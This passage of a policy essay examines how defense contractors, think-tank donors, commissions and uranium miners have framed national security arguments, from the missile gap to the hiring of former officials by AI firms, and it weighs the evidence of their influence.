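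Contractors became involved through Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, America's first ICBM. Lanphier had been an assistant to Stuart Symington when Symington was secretary of the Air Force. By 1958 Symington was a Democratic senator who hoped to become president. Lanphier told him that the CIA was missing most of the Soviet missile tests, and on August 6 the two went to see Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, to argue the point.

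Symington then took the claim to President Eisenhower. In his *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, he contrasts the CIA's count of six ICBM tests with counts of about 80 and about 55 from two other sources. He also complains that there are no known plans to build more than 120 to 130 launchers for the Atlas and another missile, the Titan. The letter names Lanphier as present at the meeting with Dulles but doesn't mention that he worked for the company that made the Atlas.

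An intelligence committee spent a couple of weeks looking into Lanphier's claim and found nothing to support it. It suspected that his sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier did have one good argument. He knew from his experience at Convair that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so the Soviets could not be on course for 500 missiles after only six tests. He concluded that the CIA had missed many tests. In fact, the Soviets weren't building 500 missiles, as Dulles's staff came to realize over the following months.

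Eisenhower privately suspected that missile makers were encouraging Congress and the public to demand larger programs, and Time said Lanphier's speeches seemed to confirm this. Eisenhower had asked an aide what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him more confident in resisting claims of a missile gap. But he couldn't explain his confidence in public without revealing spy flights over the Soviet Union.

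| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| All agencies, December 1957 | 500 operational, perhaps by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| All agencies, February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| Air Force, 1960 | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| All agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| Later historical accounts | Two deployed by the end of 1960; four in all |

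In the last row, the 1960 figure comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the total of four comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

In 1960, the Army and Navy had the most accurate estimate of the Soviet missile force, though it was still more than ten times too high. According to Kaplan, hardly anyone at the CIA or in the Air Force took it seriously, partly because the Army and Navy also had a financial interest. If the Soviets had few missiles, the Air Force would need fewer of its own, which would leave more money for the other services. The CIA and Air Force analysts were right about this motive, but it led them to dismiss the best estimate they had. Because both sides stood to gain from being believed, an outsider couldn't have worked out which estimate was more accurate by asking who would profit.

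Politicians and the Soviets also had reasons to exaggerate. Democrats wanted to show that Eisenhower had neglected the country's defenses, and John F. Kennedy used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, so Kennedy knew more about the intelligence than people have often claimed, but it was still uncertain enough that he could honestly side with the Air Force. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why, he said that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power".

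Satellite photographs settled the matter. U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test sites but covered too little of the country to rule out missiles elsewhere. The Air Force could still argue that the missiles were in the areas not yet photographed, and some of its officers claimed that the Soviets had hidden them in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

In August 1960 the first fully successful mission of the Corona satellite program brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. By the summer of 1961, analysts had seen enough of the Soviet Union to conclude that most suspected bases were either not missile sites or in early construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September U.S. intelligence agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force continued to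 argue for a higher number for a while.

Contractors were probably responsible for little of the scare. Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts would have alarmed Congress without Lanphier, and his claim didn't raise the official estimates. His influence came through Symington, who could repeat the claim as a senator worried about the country. The CIA review concludes that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. Howard Stoertz, who wrote the review, had belonged to the staff that prepared the estimates and had taken notes at the meeting with Lanphier, so he had his own reason to play down the estimates' importance. He writes that the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, some of them from industry, but doesn't say whether their advice raised or lowered the estimates.

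The RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked mainly for the Air Force in the late 1950s, shows how a sponsor can mislead researchers without telling them what to conclude. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including RAND, so RAND's analysts saw almost only the Air Force's figures. To be careful, they tested what would happen if the Soviets attacked with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, but they did not know that some agencies expected only 50. Their warnings that American bombers were vulnerable were sincere, and reached a wide audience when RAND's Albert Wohlstetter published an influential article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. But RAND's work could not independently confirm the Air Force's numbers, because it relied on them.

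### The US Committee to Expand NATO

In the 1990s Bruce Jackson was both a Lockheed Martin executive and the president of the US Committee to Expand NATO, a private group that lobbied for admitting former communist countries to the alliance. *Expanding Nato Means Boon For Arms Makers*, The Spokesman-Review's reprint of a June 1997 New York Times report, describes him directing strategic planning at the world's largest weapons maker by day and giving dinners for senators at night. Jackson said he kept the two roles separate. *Lobbyist believes terrorism can't halt NATO expansion* (Johansson, 2001) reports that he still held both roles in November 2001, when he was Lockheed's vice president for strategy and planning.

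Contractors stood to make a lot of money from NATO's expansion, because new members would have to replace Soviet equipment with weapons that worked with the alliance's. An official of the contractors' trade association put the potential market for fighter jets alone at $10 billion, and said that whoever got in first would "have a lock for the next quarter-century". Poland joined in 1999 and agreed in March 2003 to buy 48 F-16 fighters from Lockheed, with $5.5 billion in financing that the US government guaranteed.

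Jackson also lobbied energetically. In *Bruce Jackson*, a magazine profile from around the end of 2003, Evans quotes him as saying the committee organized well over 1,000 meetings with senators and other members of Congress. He recalled that when the work began in 1995, about 80% of think tanks were on record against expansion.

These well-documented facts establish a serious conflict of interest, but not that arms sales drove the expansion of NATO. The timing is strong evidence that they didn't drive the original decision. Václav Havel and Lech Wałęsa, the presidents of the Czech Republic and Poland, urged Bill Clinton to admit their countries when they visited Washington in April 1993. Time's *How Clinton Decided on NATO Expansion* reports that they had made no progress with the previous president, but that Clinton was intrigued. Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, became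 the most important early supporter inside the government, according to Brookings (2016). In January 1994 Clinton said in Prague that the question was no longer whether NATO would enlarge but when and how, as Goldgeier (2016) recounts. Jackson's campaign began the following year, by his account.

Clinton's officials continued to argue about how to expand NATO. Some wanted to offer full membership quickly to a few countries, and others preferred a slower approach that would include more. In *How to Enlarge NATO*, Sarotte (2019) uses declassified documents to attribute the first group's victory to Russian missteps, pressure from Central and East European leaders, and the Republicans' success in the 1994 elections, and does not list contractors as a cause.

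Jackson's committee could have mattered more in the Senate, which had to approve new members by a two-thirds vote. A diplomat told Evans that the countries' admission "was Bruce's work", but diplomats may give too much credit to the lobbyist they keep meeting. The number of meetings measures effort, but to estimate the effect we would need to know which senators changed their minds after meeting Jackson, and whether they would have done so anyway.

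Jackson told Evans that he had no contracts with Lockheed, that the company had never funded any of his groups, and that he financed himself with money he had made in banking. He also dismissed Eastern Europe as a tiny arms market compared with Singapore or Israel. These answers are less reassuring than they sound, because Lockheed employed him during most of the campaign and so was paying his salary even if it gave the committee nothing. The company's motive also depended on what it expected in 1997, when its trade association was talking about a $10 billion market.

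But there is better evidence that Jackson was sincere. The diplomat said that Lockheed disliked Jackson's activities and eventually parted ways with him. After leaving, Jackson set up a new project to help countries farther east, such as Georgia and Ukraine. He had also drafted a letter in which ten East European governments supported the coming invasion of Iraq. *Testimony Before The Senate Foreign Relations Committee On NATO Enlargement* (Jackson, 2003) presents the admission of seven more countries as part of a long effort to build a Europe "that is whole and free". He seems to have believed in a cause that happened to suit his employer. Senators could have considered his arguments fairly and still wanted to know who paid him.

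### Who pays think tanks

A think tank's report usually seems more independent than a company's, which gives contractors a reason to fund think tanks. American think tanks don't have to disclose their donors, and many that choose to do so give only broad ranges for the amounts.

The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023) is among the most detailed attempts to measure the effect. Quincy looked at 33 leading foreign policy think tanks and could identify donors for 27. Of those 27, 21 took money from the Pentagon or its contractors, including all of the top ten. Quincy added up the lowest figure in each published range and found that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) had received at least $2.2 million from contractors in its most recent year of published data. The Atlantic Council received at least $1.3 million from the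 Pentagon and contractors in 2021.

Quincy then searched articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from March 2022 through January 2023 for mentions of the 33 think tanks in connection with American arms and the war in Ukraine. It found 1,247. Think tanks with defense money accounted for 1,064 of them, or 85%, and those without it for 147, or 12%. The rest were of think tanks whose donors Quincy couldn't identify.

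Quincy emphasizes that newspapers cited think tanks that received defense money seven times as often as those that did not, but there were 21 recipients and only six non-recipients. If journalists had chosen at random among these 27 think tanks with known donors, 78% of their citations would still have gone to recipients. Recipients averaged about 51 mentions each and non-recipients about 25. Even that comparison is fragile, because Human Rights Watch alone had 118 of the non-recipients' 147 mentions.

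Quincy also defines recipients very broadly. It includes the Carnegie Endowment, which gets less than 1% of its money from contractors. It also includes RAND, which earns more than half its revenue from national security agencies but refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon. Without these two, the 85% would fall to 72%. RAND probably should not count in a measure of contractors' influence, though its dependence on government agencies may cause a different bias.

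The study's evidence on what the experts said is weaker. Quincy read the ten most recent Ukraine publications from each of the top ten think tanks, and the last ten newspaper mentions of each of the five the papers cited most. It found that the heavily funded think tanks were more likely to support sending weapons and raising military spending. The study illustrates this pattern with quotations instead of scoring each publication, so another researcher couldn't easily check whether the examples are typical.

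Even a perfectly measured pattern could have several explanations. A think tank that employs many retired officers and weapons analysts will tend to favor military solutions, and it will also attract both reporters' questions about weapons and contractors' donations. Human Rights Watch wrote about war crimes because investigating them is part of its work. Quincy acknowledges that it found a correlation and did not show that funding caused anyone's views. It also grants that experts may have many reasons for supporting more military spending, including the wish to protect Ukrainians, but these caveats have been repeated much less widely than the headline figures.

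Quincy itself campaigns for a less military American foreign policy, and it complains in the study that few think tanks had critically examined the roughly $48.7 billion in military spending that Washington had approved for the war. A think tank that wanted more aid for Ukraine would have had little reason to carry out this research. Quincy's position is a good reason to check its arithmetic and definitions, which anyone can do using the full table of mentions published in the study.

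Evidence about particular reports is more persuasive than the counts. Quincy cites a New York Times investigation, which found that a 2014 CSIS report "reflected the defense industry's priorities" and that CSIS staff then arranged meetings with officials and congressional aides to promote its recommendations. At the Hudson Institute, a contractor that paid for a project received regular briefings and could suggest changes to early drafts. The influence is probably more often indirect. Analysts may avoid topics that would annoy a donor, as some have admitted in research on nuclear weapons policy, or donors may support people who already agree with them.

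A CSIS report on American munitions, *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, shows how hard the conflict can be to see. It recommended a strategic reserve of munitions, which would mean large orders for manufacturers. It quoted the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, a CSIS donor, but did not mention the donations, and neither did the newspapers that cited the report. CSIS told Quincy that its website lists all its donors, that a report names its funders when they have paid for it specifically, and that this one was produced with general funds. Under that policy, a report need not disclose general donations, even though they can create the same conflict.

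The report's main claim may still be right. The war used up artillery shells very quickly, and an official could compare American stocks with Ukraine's rate of fire without trusting CSIS. It would be harder to check how large the reserve should be, and a donor would profit from every increase.

Quincy has since expanded its tracking. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, 2025) introduces a public database of the money that 50 leading American think tanks received over five years from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. The database also gives each think tank a transparency score. It is useful but leaves out private foundations, which have been more important in AI policy.

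The foundation Coefficient Giving funded both RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center where several of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls had worked. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. According to Transformer, the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, and Dario Amodei credited his 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies to a RAND draft. The foundation isn't a contractor and doesn't earn more if Washington restricts chip sales. But an official who hears the same advice from Anthropic, RAND and a congressional fellow may be hearing from one network rather than three independent sources.

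### Two official commissions

Congress sometimes asks a commission of outside experts to review an area of policy. People with recent experience of defense or technology are likely to have worked in industry, so a commission that excluded anyone with industry ties would know less. A commission's report carries the authority of Congress, which a company paper lacks.

The Commission on the National Defense Strategy reviews the Pentagon's main strategy document. Gary Roughead, a retired admiral on the board of the major contractor Northrop Grumman, co-chaired the commission for its 2018 report. Large companies usually pay directors partly in stock and must name them in public filings, so this conflict was easy to discover. The commission recommended that the defense budget grow by 3% to 5% a year above inflation. Northrop Grumman would have benefited, but the defense secretary and the country's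 top general had already asked for the same growth, so the figure didn't originate with Roughead. Congress did not sustain that growth for long, and the defense budget it authorized for 2021 was almost the same as the one for 2020.

A second commission, with different chairs, again called for much higher spending in 2024. It added that Congress should pay for the increase with higher taxes and changes to entitlement programs such as Social Security and Medicare. A group that wanted only to help contractors would have had little reason to attach such an unpopular condition.

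The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is a closer precedent for the AI companies' present role. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other members included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared to compete with China. It called for more federal money for AI research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

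The government adopted some of the commission's recommendations. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, a little more than double but far short of five times. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, each of which had a current or former executive on the commission.

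The four companies were the obvious American suppliers and would probably have won that contract without the commission. Self-interest also doesn't explain the export controls well, since they hurt American toolmakers and chip companies and did little for cloud providers at the time. The recommendation for closer ties with commercial suppliers deserves the most suspicion, because the members' own companies were among the few that could benefit and the case for it relied heavily on the members' judgment of what the Pentagon lacked.

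The disclosure rules gave the public only part of the information it needed for such judgments. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the law on advisory committees, which generally opens their meetings and documents to the public but does not require members to publish what they own. Anyone could look up Catz's shares in Oracle, because securities law requires top executives of listed companies to report them. Schmidt was also a venture investor, and those filings don't cover stakes in private start-ups. The commission could easily have listed members' investments beside each recommendation.

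The commission may have had more influence through its people than through what it wrote. Jason Matheny, who served on it, later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, along with Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. According to Transformer, WIRED attributed much of the work on the 2022 export controls to this group. Matheny later became head of RAND.

### From government to industry, and back

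Contractors have long hired former officials. Lanphier went from the Air Force secretary's office to Convair. Jackson worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1986 to 1990 (dates from Militarist Monitor's *Bruce Jackson*), then joined an investment bank and later Martin Marietta, which merged with Lockheed to form Lockheed Martin. Such people know how the government makes decisions and have access to their former colleagues.

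Frontier developers now do the same. Chhabra went to Anthropic and Sasha Baker to OpenAI, and Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as head of the National Security Agency. In the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, Baker said she enjoys that her job lets her "still be part of the same kinds of conversations" she had at the Pentagon. The host, Colin Kahl, had worked with both guests in government and introduced them as good friends, but he asked them some hard questions, including whether export controls were a fool's errand.

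These companies' new employees may have held their opinions before they were hired. Chhabra worked on restricting China's access to chips when he was in government, so Anthropic's salary can't explain why he favors the restrictions. The company hired someone who already agreed with it and gave him a full-time job making the case. Even if everyone involved is sincere, the public debate will tilt toward views that some company wants to pay for. Former officials who think chip controls are a mistake can work for Nvidia, but those who think both companies are wrong have no comparable employer.

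The prospect of a job could also affect officials while they are still in government. Someone who hopes to work for a frontier developer in two years has a reason not to antagonize it now. There is no evidence that this influenced Baker or Chhabra, but such evidence would be very hard to find, since an official who decides not to propose a rule seldom records the decision.

People also move in the other direction. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has advised the head of Palantir, which sells software to the military. David Sacks, who called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, was President Trump's AI czar. Transformer describes him as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Of these, xAI competes directly with Anthropic, but Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it isn't obvious which way Sacks's holdings would have pushed him.

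## The nuclear industry's national security arguments

Uranium miners and reactor operators have made national security arguments under their own names, more openly than most defense contractors. In 2018, two small mining companies told the government that imported uranium endangered the country, and the much larger companies that ran the reactors replied that the miners' remedy would do more harm.

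A country can have plenty of uranium mines and still depend on a rival for enrichment, because uranium goes through several stages before it reaches a reactor. Miners extract the ore, and a mill processes it into a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the concentrate into a gas, an enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a fabricator makes the fuel rods.

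### The 2018 petition

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. Any interested party, including a company that would profit from the restrictions, can ask the Commerce Department to investigate. Commerce then has 270 days to report, and the president has 90 days to decide. Both must consider how foreign competition affects individual domestic industries, so an industry in trouble can fairly easily present its decline as a security problem.

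Energy Fuels and Ur-Energy filed their petition on January 16, 2018. In their joint announcement, Ur-Energy and Energy Fuels (2018) said that state-owned and state-subsidized enterprises in Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan met nearly 40% of US demand, while domestic mines met less than 5%. They wanted the government to reserve 25% of the market for American uranium and require federal agencies to buy it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Commerce Reviewing Section 232 Petition on Uranium Imports* (2018). The two companies produced more than half of US uranium in 2017, by Ur-Energy's account, so they could expect a large share of any reserved market.

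The reactor operators had an equally obvious interest in cheap fuel. Exelon, the largest of them, told the Commerce Department that a quota would raise prices and close more nuclear plants, "thereby eroding national security" (Cama, 2019, *Dollars fly as utilities, miners brawl over uranium quotas*). In *Section 232 comments oppose domestic uranium quota* (2018), the Ad Hoc Utilities Group, which spoke for reactor operators, accused the miners of seeking leverage over prices "under the pretense of national security" and said that hardly anyone without a vested interest supported the quota.

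Cama reports that the American arm of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, opposed the quota like the operators, paying lobbyists up to $500,000. On the miners' side, Energy Fuels had employed a lobbying firm where Andrew Wheeler worked on its account until mid-2017, and by the time of the decision Wheeler was running the Environmental Protection Agency.

People outside the industry also disagreed. The Heritage Foundation (2018), a conservative think tank, found no clear national security imperative in the petition and warned that earlier protection had damaged uranium mining. The Hudson Institute's *Opponents of Trade Relief for Uranium Mining Have Unconvincing Case* pointed out that Russia had already cut off Ukraine's natural gas and restricted its nuclear fuel supply.

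The reactor industry commissioned a study that put the quota's cost at $500 million to $800 million a year, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Uranium Quota Likely to Add Additional Economic Stress to Industry*. That would have been roughly $5 million to $8 million for each of the country's 98 reactors. Figures that Commerce published later imply a much lower cost of about $180 million a year. Commerce expected American mines to supply about 6 million pounds of uranium a year at $55 a pound, when the spot price was around $25.

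The Nuclear Energy Institute, the reactor industry's trade association, opposed the quota but conceded that losing domestic mining altogether would significantly harm US strategic interests. That concession deserves extra weight because it was inconvenient for the institute to make. The miners and their opponents therefore agreed that the country should keep some uranium mines, but disagreed about who should pay for them.

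### Commerce's finding and the President's refusal

Commerce opened its investigation in July 2018 and delivered its report on April 14, 2019. It largely sided with the miners, concluding that uranium imports threatened to impair national security. The report, published in 2021 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Effect of Imports of Uranium on the National Security*, found that imports had risen from 51% of reactor operators' needs in 1987 to 93% in 2018, and that employment in the fuel industry had fallen by 47% since 2009.

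Its military argument was that international agreements restrict most imported uranium to peaceful uses, so the uranium in warheads and submarine reactors must generally be American. This is a good reason to keep the ability to mine, but it doesn't show that the need was urgent. *Effects of Imports of Uranium on the National Security* summarizes an earlier Commerce investigation, completed in 1989, which concluded that the armed forces could rely on stockpiles in an emergency.

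Commerce recommended that American mines eventually supply 25% of the uranium that reactor operators used, the same share the petitioners had requested. It used an industry survey to estimate how much producers had to sell to stay financially viable, and based the 25% on that. The figure was not an estimate of how much uranium the country would need in a crisis.

The report also contains the best evidence against the quota. Between 2014 and 2018, Russian mines provided only 0.2% of the concentrate that American reactor operators bought. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan provided 25%, and also produced about a quarter of what Canadian and Australian companies delivered, which brings their share to about 38%. The petitioners' "nearly 40%" was thus about right, but hardly any of it came from Russian mines. (Kazakhstan does send some of its uranium out through Russia, so its supplies were not entirely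 safe from Moscow.)

America's direct dependence on Russia was in enrichment, where Russia provided 20% of the services that operators bought. A quota for American miners would not have reduced that dependence. Under the first of Commerce's three options, operators could have imported uranium from Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan or China only if they also bought enough from American mines. Russian enrichment would have stayed at about its existing level, under a trade agreement that already limited it.

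On July 12, 2019, President Trump wrote in the White House's *The Effect of Uranium Imports on the National Security* that "at this time" he did not agree with Commerce's finding that imports threatened national security. He did agree that the difficulty of producing uranium at home was "an issue of national security", and noted that mining was only one part of the supply chain. He set up a Nuclear Fuel Working Group to examine the rest of it within 90 days. His decision was close to Commerce's third option, which had no import limits.

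The reactor industry described the outcome more favorably than the memorandum justified. In *NEI Applauds President Trump Decision on Uranium Imports*, the president of the Nuclear Energy Institute praised a decision "that uranium imports do not threaten national security". Few people could check whether President Trump had been right to reject the Commerce Department's finding, because the department did not publish its report until July 2021, and then with parts blacked out.

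In August 2019, once the quota was no longer an option, the miners' and operators' associations both asked the working group to reopen federal land to uranium mining, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Letter to U.S. Nuclear Fuel Working Group* (2019). The change would have ended a 2012 ban on new mining claims around the Grand Canyon. Their agreement was weak evidence for the idea, because both groups would have gained from it and other people would have borne the environmental risks.

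The working group published its strategy in April 2020. The Department of Energy's fact sheet, *Strategy to Restore American Nuclear Energy Leadership*, warned that America was "on the brink" of losing its ability to produce uranium. The main proposal for helping miners was for the government to buy American uranium for a national reserve. Congress provided $75 million for the reserve that December. Two years later, the government agreed to buy 300,000 pounds from Energy Fuels for $18.5 million and smaller amounts from other companies, including Ur-Energy.

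The petitioners thus got a small version of their second request, for government purchases, and it was a better policy than the quota. The cost appeared in the federal budget instead of in electricity bills, Congress could decide each year whether to spend more, and the government owned uranium it could use in an emergency.

### The claim after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the miners' warning look much more credible. In 2019 a spokesman for the operators had called it "disingenuous" to say that America would become more dependent on Russia, because a cap limited Russian imports to 20%. But the United States had let itself depend on that 20%, and it kept buying Russian enriched uranium for years after the invasion.

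Congress banned the imports in 2024, with waivers available until 2028. torre.news' *Russia remains top uranium fuel supplier to US* reports that Moscow retaliated that November by temporarily capping its exports. It also mentions reports of a waiver allowing Constellation, which took over Exelon's reactors in 2022, to keep buying from Russia. Russia was at war in Europe four years after Exelon dismissed the security argument.

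The ban has not yet reduced America's dependence on Russian enrichment. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), Russia supplied 20% of enrichment for American reactors in 2024 and 26% in 2025, more than any other country, including the United States (23%). Operators may have been taking deliveries early while they still could, so one year's increase doesn't establish a trend.

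A mining quota would not have prevented this, because operators would still have needed someone to enrich the yellowcake even if American mines had supplied a quarter of it. Trump accepted this point in his proclamation of January 14, 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Processed Critical Minerals and Their Derivative Products*, where he wrote that mining a mineral at home does not protect the country if it still depends on foreigners for processing. This time he agreed with Commerce's finding that imports of processed minerals, which in that investigation included uranium, threatened national security.

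The miners can reply that a quota would at least have kept more mines open. Prices have since risen enough to allow a rough test of how much American mines would produce. Operators paid an average of $58.46 a pound in 2025. But American output was only 2.1 million pounds, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. uranium production more than tripled in 2025* (2026). That was the most since 2017 but about a third of what Commerce had expected at $55 a pound.

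The comparison is a little unfair to Commerce. Adjusted for inflation, $55 in 2019 was equivalent to nearly $70 in 2025, and only new contracts and spot purchases reached that level. Idle mines also take two to five years to restart, and output was still rising in early 2026. A guaranteed market from 2020 might have persuaded companies to restart them sooner. Even so, reactor operators could easily have been legally required to buy more American uranium than was available, at whatever price the few sellers charged.

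Policy in 2026 focuses more on enrichment and relies on public money and negotiations rather than a quota. In July, the enrichment company Centrus signed a $900 million contract with the Energy Department (Patel, 2026, *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract*). The January proclamation ordered talks with trading partners and asked officials to consider minimum prices for critical minerals. By June, the talks had run into problems over cost and governance, according to *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* (2026).

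The administration has also helped miners by approving new projects quickly. It reviewed one Utah mine in 11 days, citing a national energy emergency, and more than a dozen Democratic attorneys general now cite that mine in a lawsuit over the emergency declaration. *Uranium mining grows as Trump seeks to feed a nuclear boom* (Northey, 2026) quotes Jonathan Hinze, who runs a nuclear market research company. Hinze credits the market, not the administration's policies, for the rise in output. He says the US usually produces only 1% or 2% of the world's uranium.

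The miners' petition was right that relying on Russia and its neighbors was risky, and its figures were mostly sound. An official who dismissed the miners as self-interested would have missed a real warning. But the quota they proposed was a poor remedy, because it addressed the part of the problem they could profit from and would have left the dependence on Russian enrichment in place. The operators judged the quota more accurately than they judged the danger.

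The dispute also shows that a serious weakness can have no one lobbying to fix it. By 2018 the enrichment industry, which would have gained most from fixing the problem, barely existed in the United States, and no American enrichment company filed a petition. Centrus had given up commercial enrichment in 2013 and was reselling Russian supplies, so it had little reason to want them restricted. The country's only commercial enrichment plant belonged to Urenco, a European company that lobbied against quotas.

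### Reactor exports and IP3's plan for Saudi Arabia

Reactor companies often argue, much as Nvidia does about selling chips to China, that if American companies don't build a country's reactors, Russian or Chinese companies will. A reactor runs for 60 years or more, and its owner needs fuel, parts and training throughout, so the seller gains lasting influence. American sellers must also attach conditions to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, while rivals may require less.

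The premise is partly true. Rosatom has built or is building reactors in Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and elsewhere, often with Russian loans, while China has exported large reactors only to Pakistan. But US allies sell reactors too. The United Arab Emirates ordered its first four from a South Korean company in 2009 and accepted very strict limits on its use of nuclear materials.

IP3, a company founded by retired American military officers and security officials, took this argument to the White House. It wanted American companies to lead the construction of dozens of reactors in Saudi Arabia and neighboring countries, and called this a Marshall Plan for the Middle East. Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, stated in a financial disclosure that he had been an adviser to an IP3 subsidiary during 2016. In a February 2019 report, Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee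 described whistleblowers' accounts that officials promoted the plan inside the White House in early 2017, after ethics lawyers had told them to stop.

The committee's Democrats published a second report in July 2019, drawing on about 60,000 pages of documents. They concluded that the administration had "virtually obliterated" the usual lines between government policy and corporate and foreign interests. The Republicans' own report found no impropriety in the proposed transfer of technology. The documents are good evidence of IP3's access, but they don't show that access was enough to change policy, because the administration did not carry out the plan.

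One of the best arguments for the US winning the Saudi contract was that it would impose stricter conditions than Russia. According to the committee, however, IP3 opposed insisting on the so-called gold standard, a promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can provide material for a bomb. The Emirates had made that promise, but Saudi Arabia did not want to. Weakening the conditions to win the contract would give up much of the benefit of winning it. The argument about influence would still hold, but it would be the main one left for the sale.

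IP3 also exaggerated the urgency. Saudi Arabia did not turn to Russia or China when the plan stalled. In November 2025, more than eight years after IP3 first approached the White House, the American and Saudi governments announced they had finished negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement. The threat of losing the deal to a rival was probably also useful to the Saudis in seeking better terms.

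### Do submarines and warheads need civilian reactors?

Cheap natural gas had made many American reactors unprofitable by the late 2010s, and their supporters began to argue that closing them would weaken the armed forces. In its 2019 uranium report, the Commerce Department wrote that the whole nuclear enterprise, including weapons and warship propulsion, "depends on a robust U.S. civilian nuclear power industry", and that military bases in the United States get 99% of their electricity from the commercial grid. It therefore asked federal energy regulators to make sure that nuclear plants were adequately paid for their reliability.

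The Energy Department had already drafted a plan in 2018 to subsidize unprofitable coal and nuclear plants on national security grounds. As E&E News' *Uranium trade fight splits miners and reactor operators* explains, the uranium quota would have undercut this plan by making the nuclear plants more expensive to run. Miners and operators were each asking the government to treat their own income as a matter of national security, and the government could not easily have satisfied both.

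Civilian and military nuclear work need many of the same engineers and suppliers. The weapons program also depends directly on power reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee, where the government makes tritium, a form of hydrogen that warheads need and that has to be replaced as it decays. But the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, owns Watts Bar, so closing a private reactor in Ohio or Illinois would not cut off the tritium supply.

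The navy depends even less on the civilian industry. Its reactors use highly enriched uranium, much of it from dismantled warheads, and the government has set aside enough to last for decades. Specialized contractors build the reactors, and the navy trains its own crews, many of whom later take jobs at civilian plants. If the civilian industry disappeared, naval suppliers would lose customers and their costs would rise. That would justify paying those suppliers directly, which would cost far less than supporting every unprofitable reactor.

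The White House never carried out the 2018 plan. Congress later gave existing reactors billions of dollars, mainly to keep low-carbon electricity on the grid. Federal support has since broadened, and in June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced loans to rebuild the nuclear supply chain and speed up ten large new reactors. There may be other good reasons to finance reactors, such as data centers' demand for electricity, but if the military benefit is small, officials should judge the reactors on those grounds.

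### Who pays for research on nuclear weapons policy

Officials who want a second opinion on nuclear weapons often turn to think tanks. In *No such thing as a free donation?* (*International Relations*, December 2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris examined how those think tanks are funded, including by contractors. They also interviewed people who give and receive the money.

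*Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a summary by Egeland and Pelopidas of research on 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign affairs and national security think tanks, reports that all 45 acknowledged money from companies that make nuclear weapons, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both. Money from donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons was tiny by comparison.

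The breadth of the second category makes the perfect score less striking. Every NATO member relies on nuclear deterrence, so even a small grant from the Norwegian or Dutch government would put a think tank on the list. Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge that some of the 45 get only a small part of their budget from such sources, and that most think tanks don't publish exact amounts.

The interviews are more informative. Analysts and grant managers described three ways in which funding affects research:

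- Outright censorship was rare. One analyst said a major funder had intervened to cancel an entire project.
- Self-censorship was common. Most of the analysts admitted that they had softened an argument or avoided a topic so as not to offend a funder, and all of them considered this a serious problem for the field.
- Funders also decide which researchers and questions get money in the first place. Egeland and Pelopidas consider this the most important effect.

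A grant manager at a company that helps produce nuclear weapons said it gave money to improve its brand and in the hope that recipients would think twice before harming its interests. The manager admitted to being "not that interested in the research and analysis they produce". This account is more credible because it makes both the company and its grantees look bad.

In *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), a Quincy Institute panel discussion, Pelopidas pointed out that the third effect doesn't require anyone to be insincere. A think tank can hire people who already agree with its funders, much as Anthropic hired Chhabra, who already favored chip controls.

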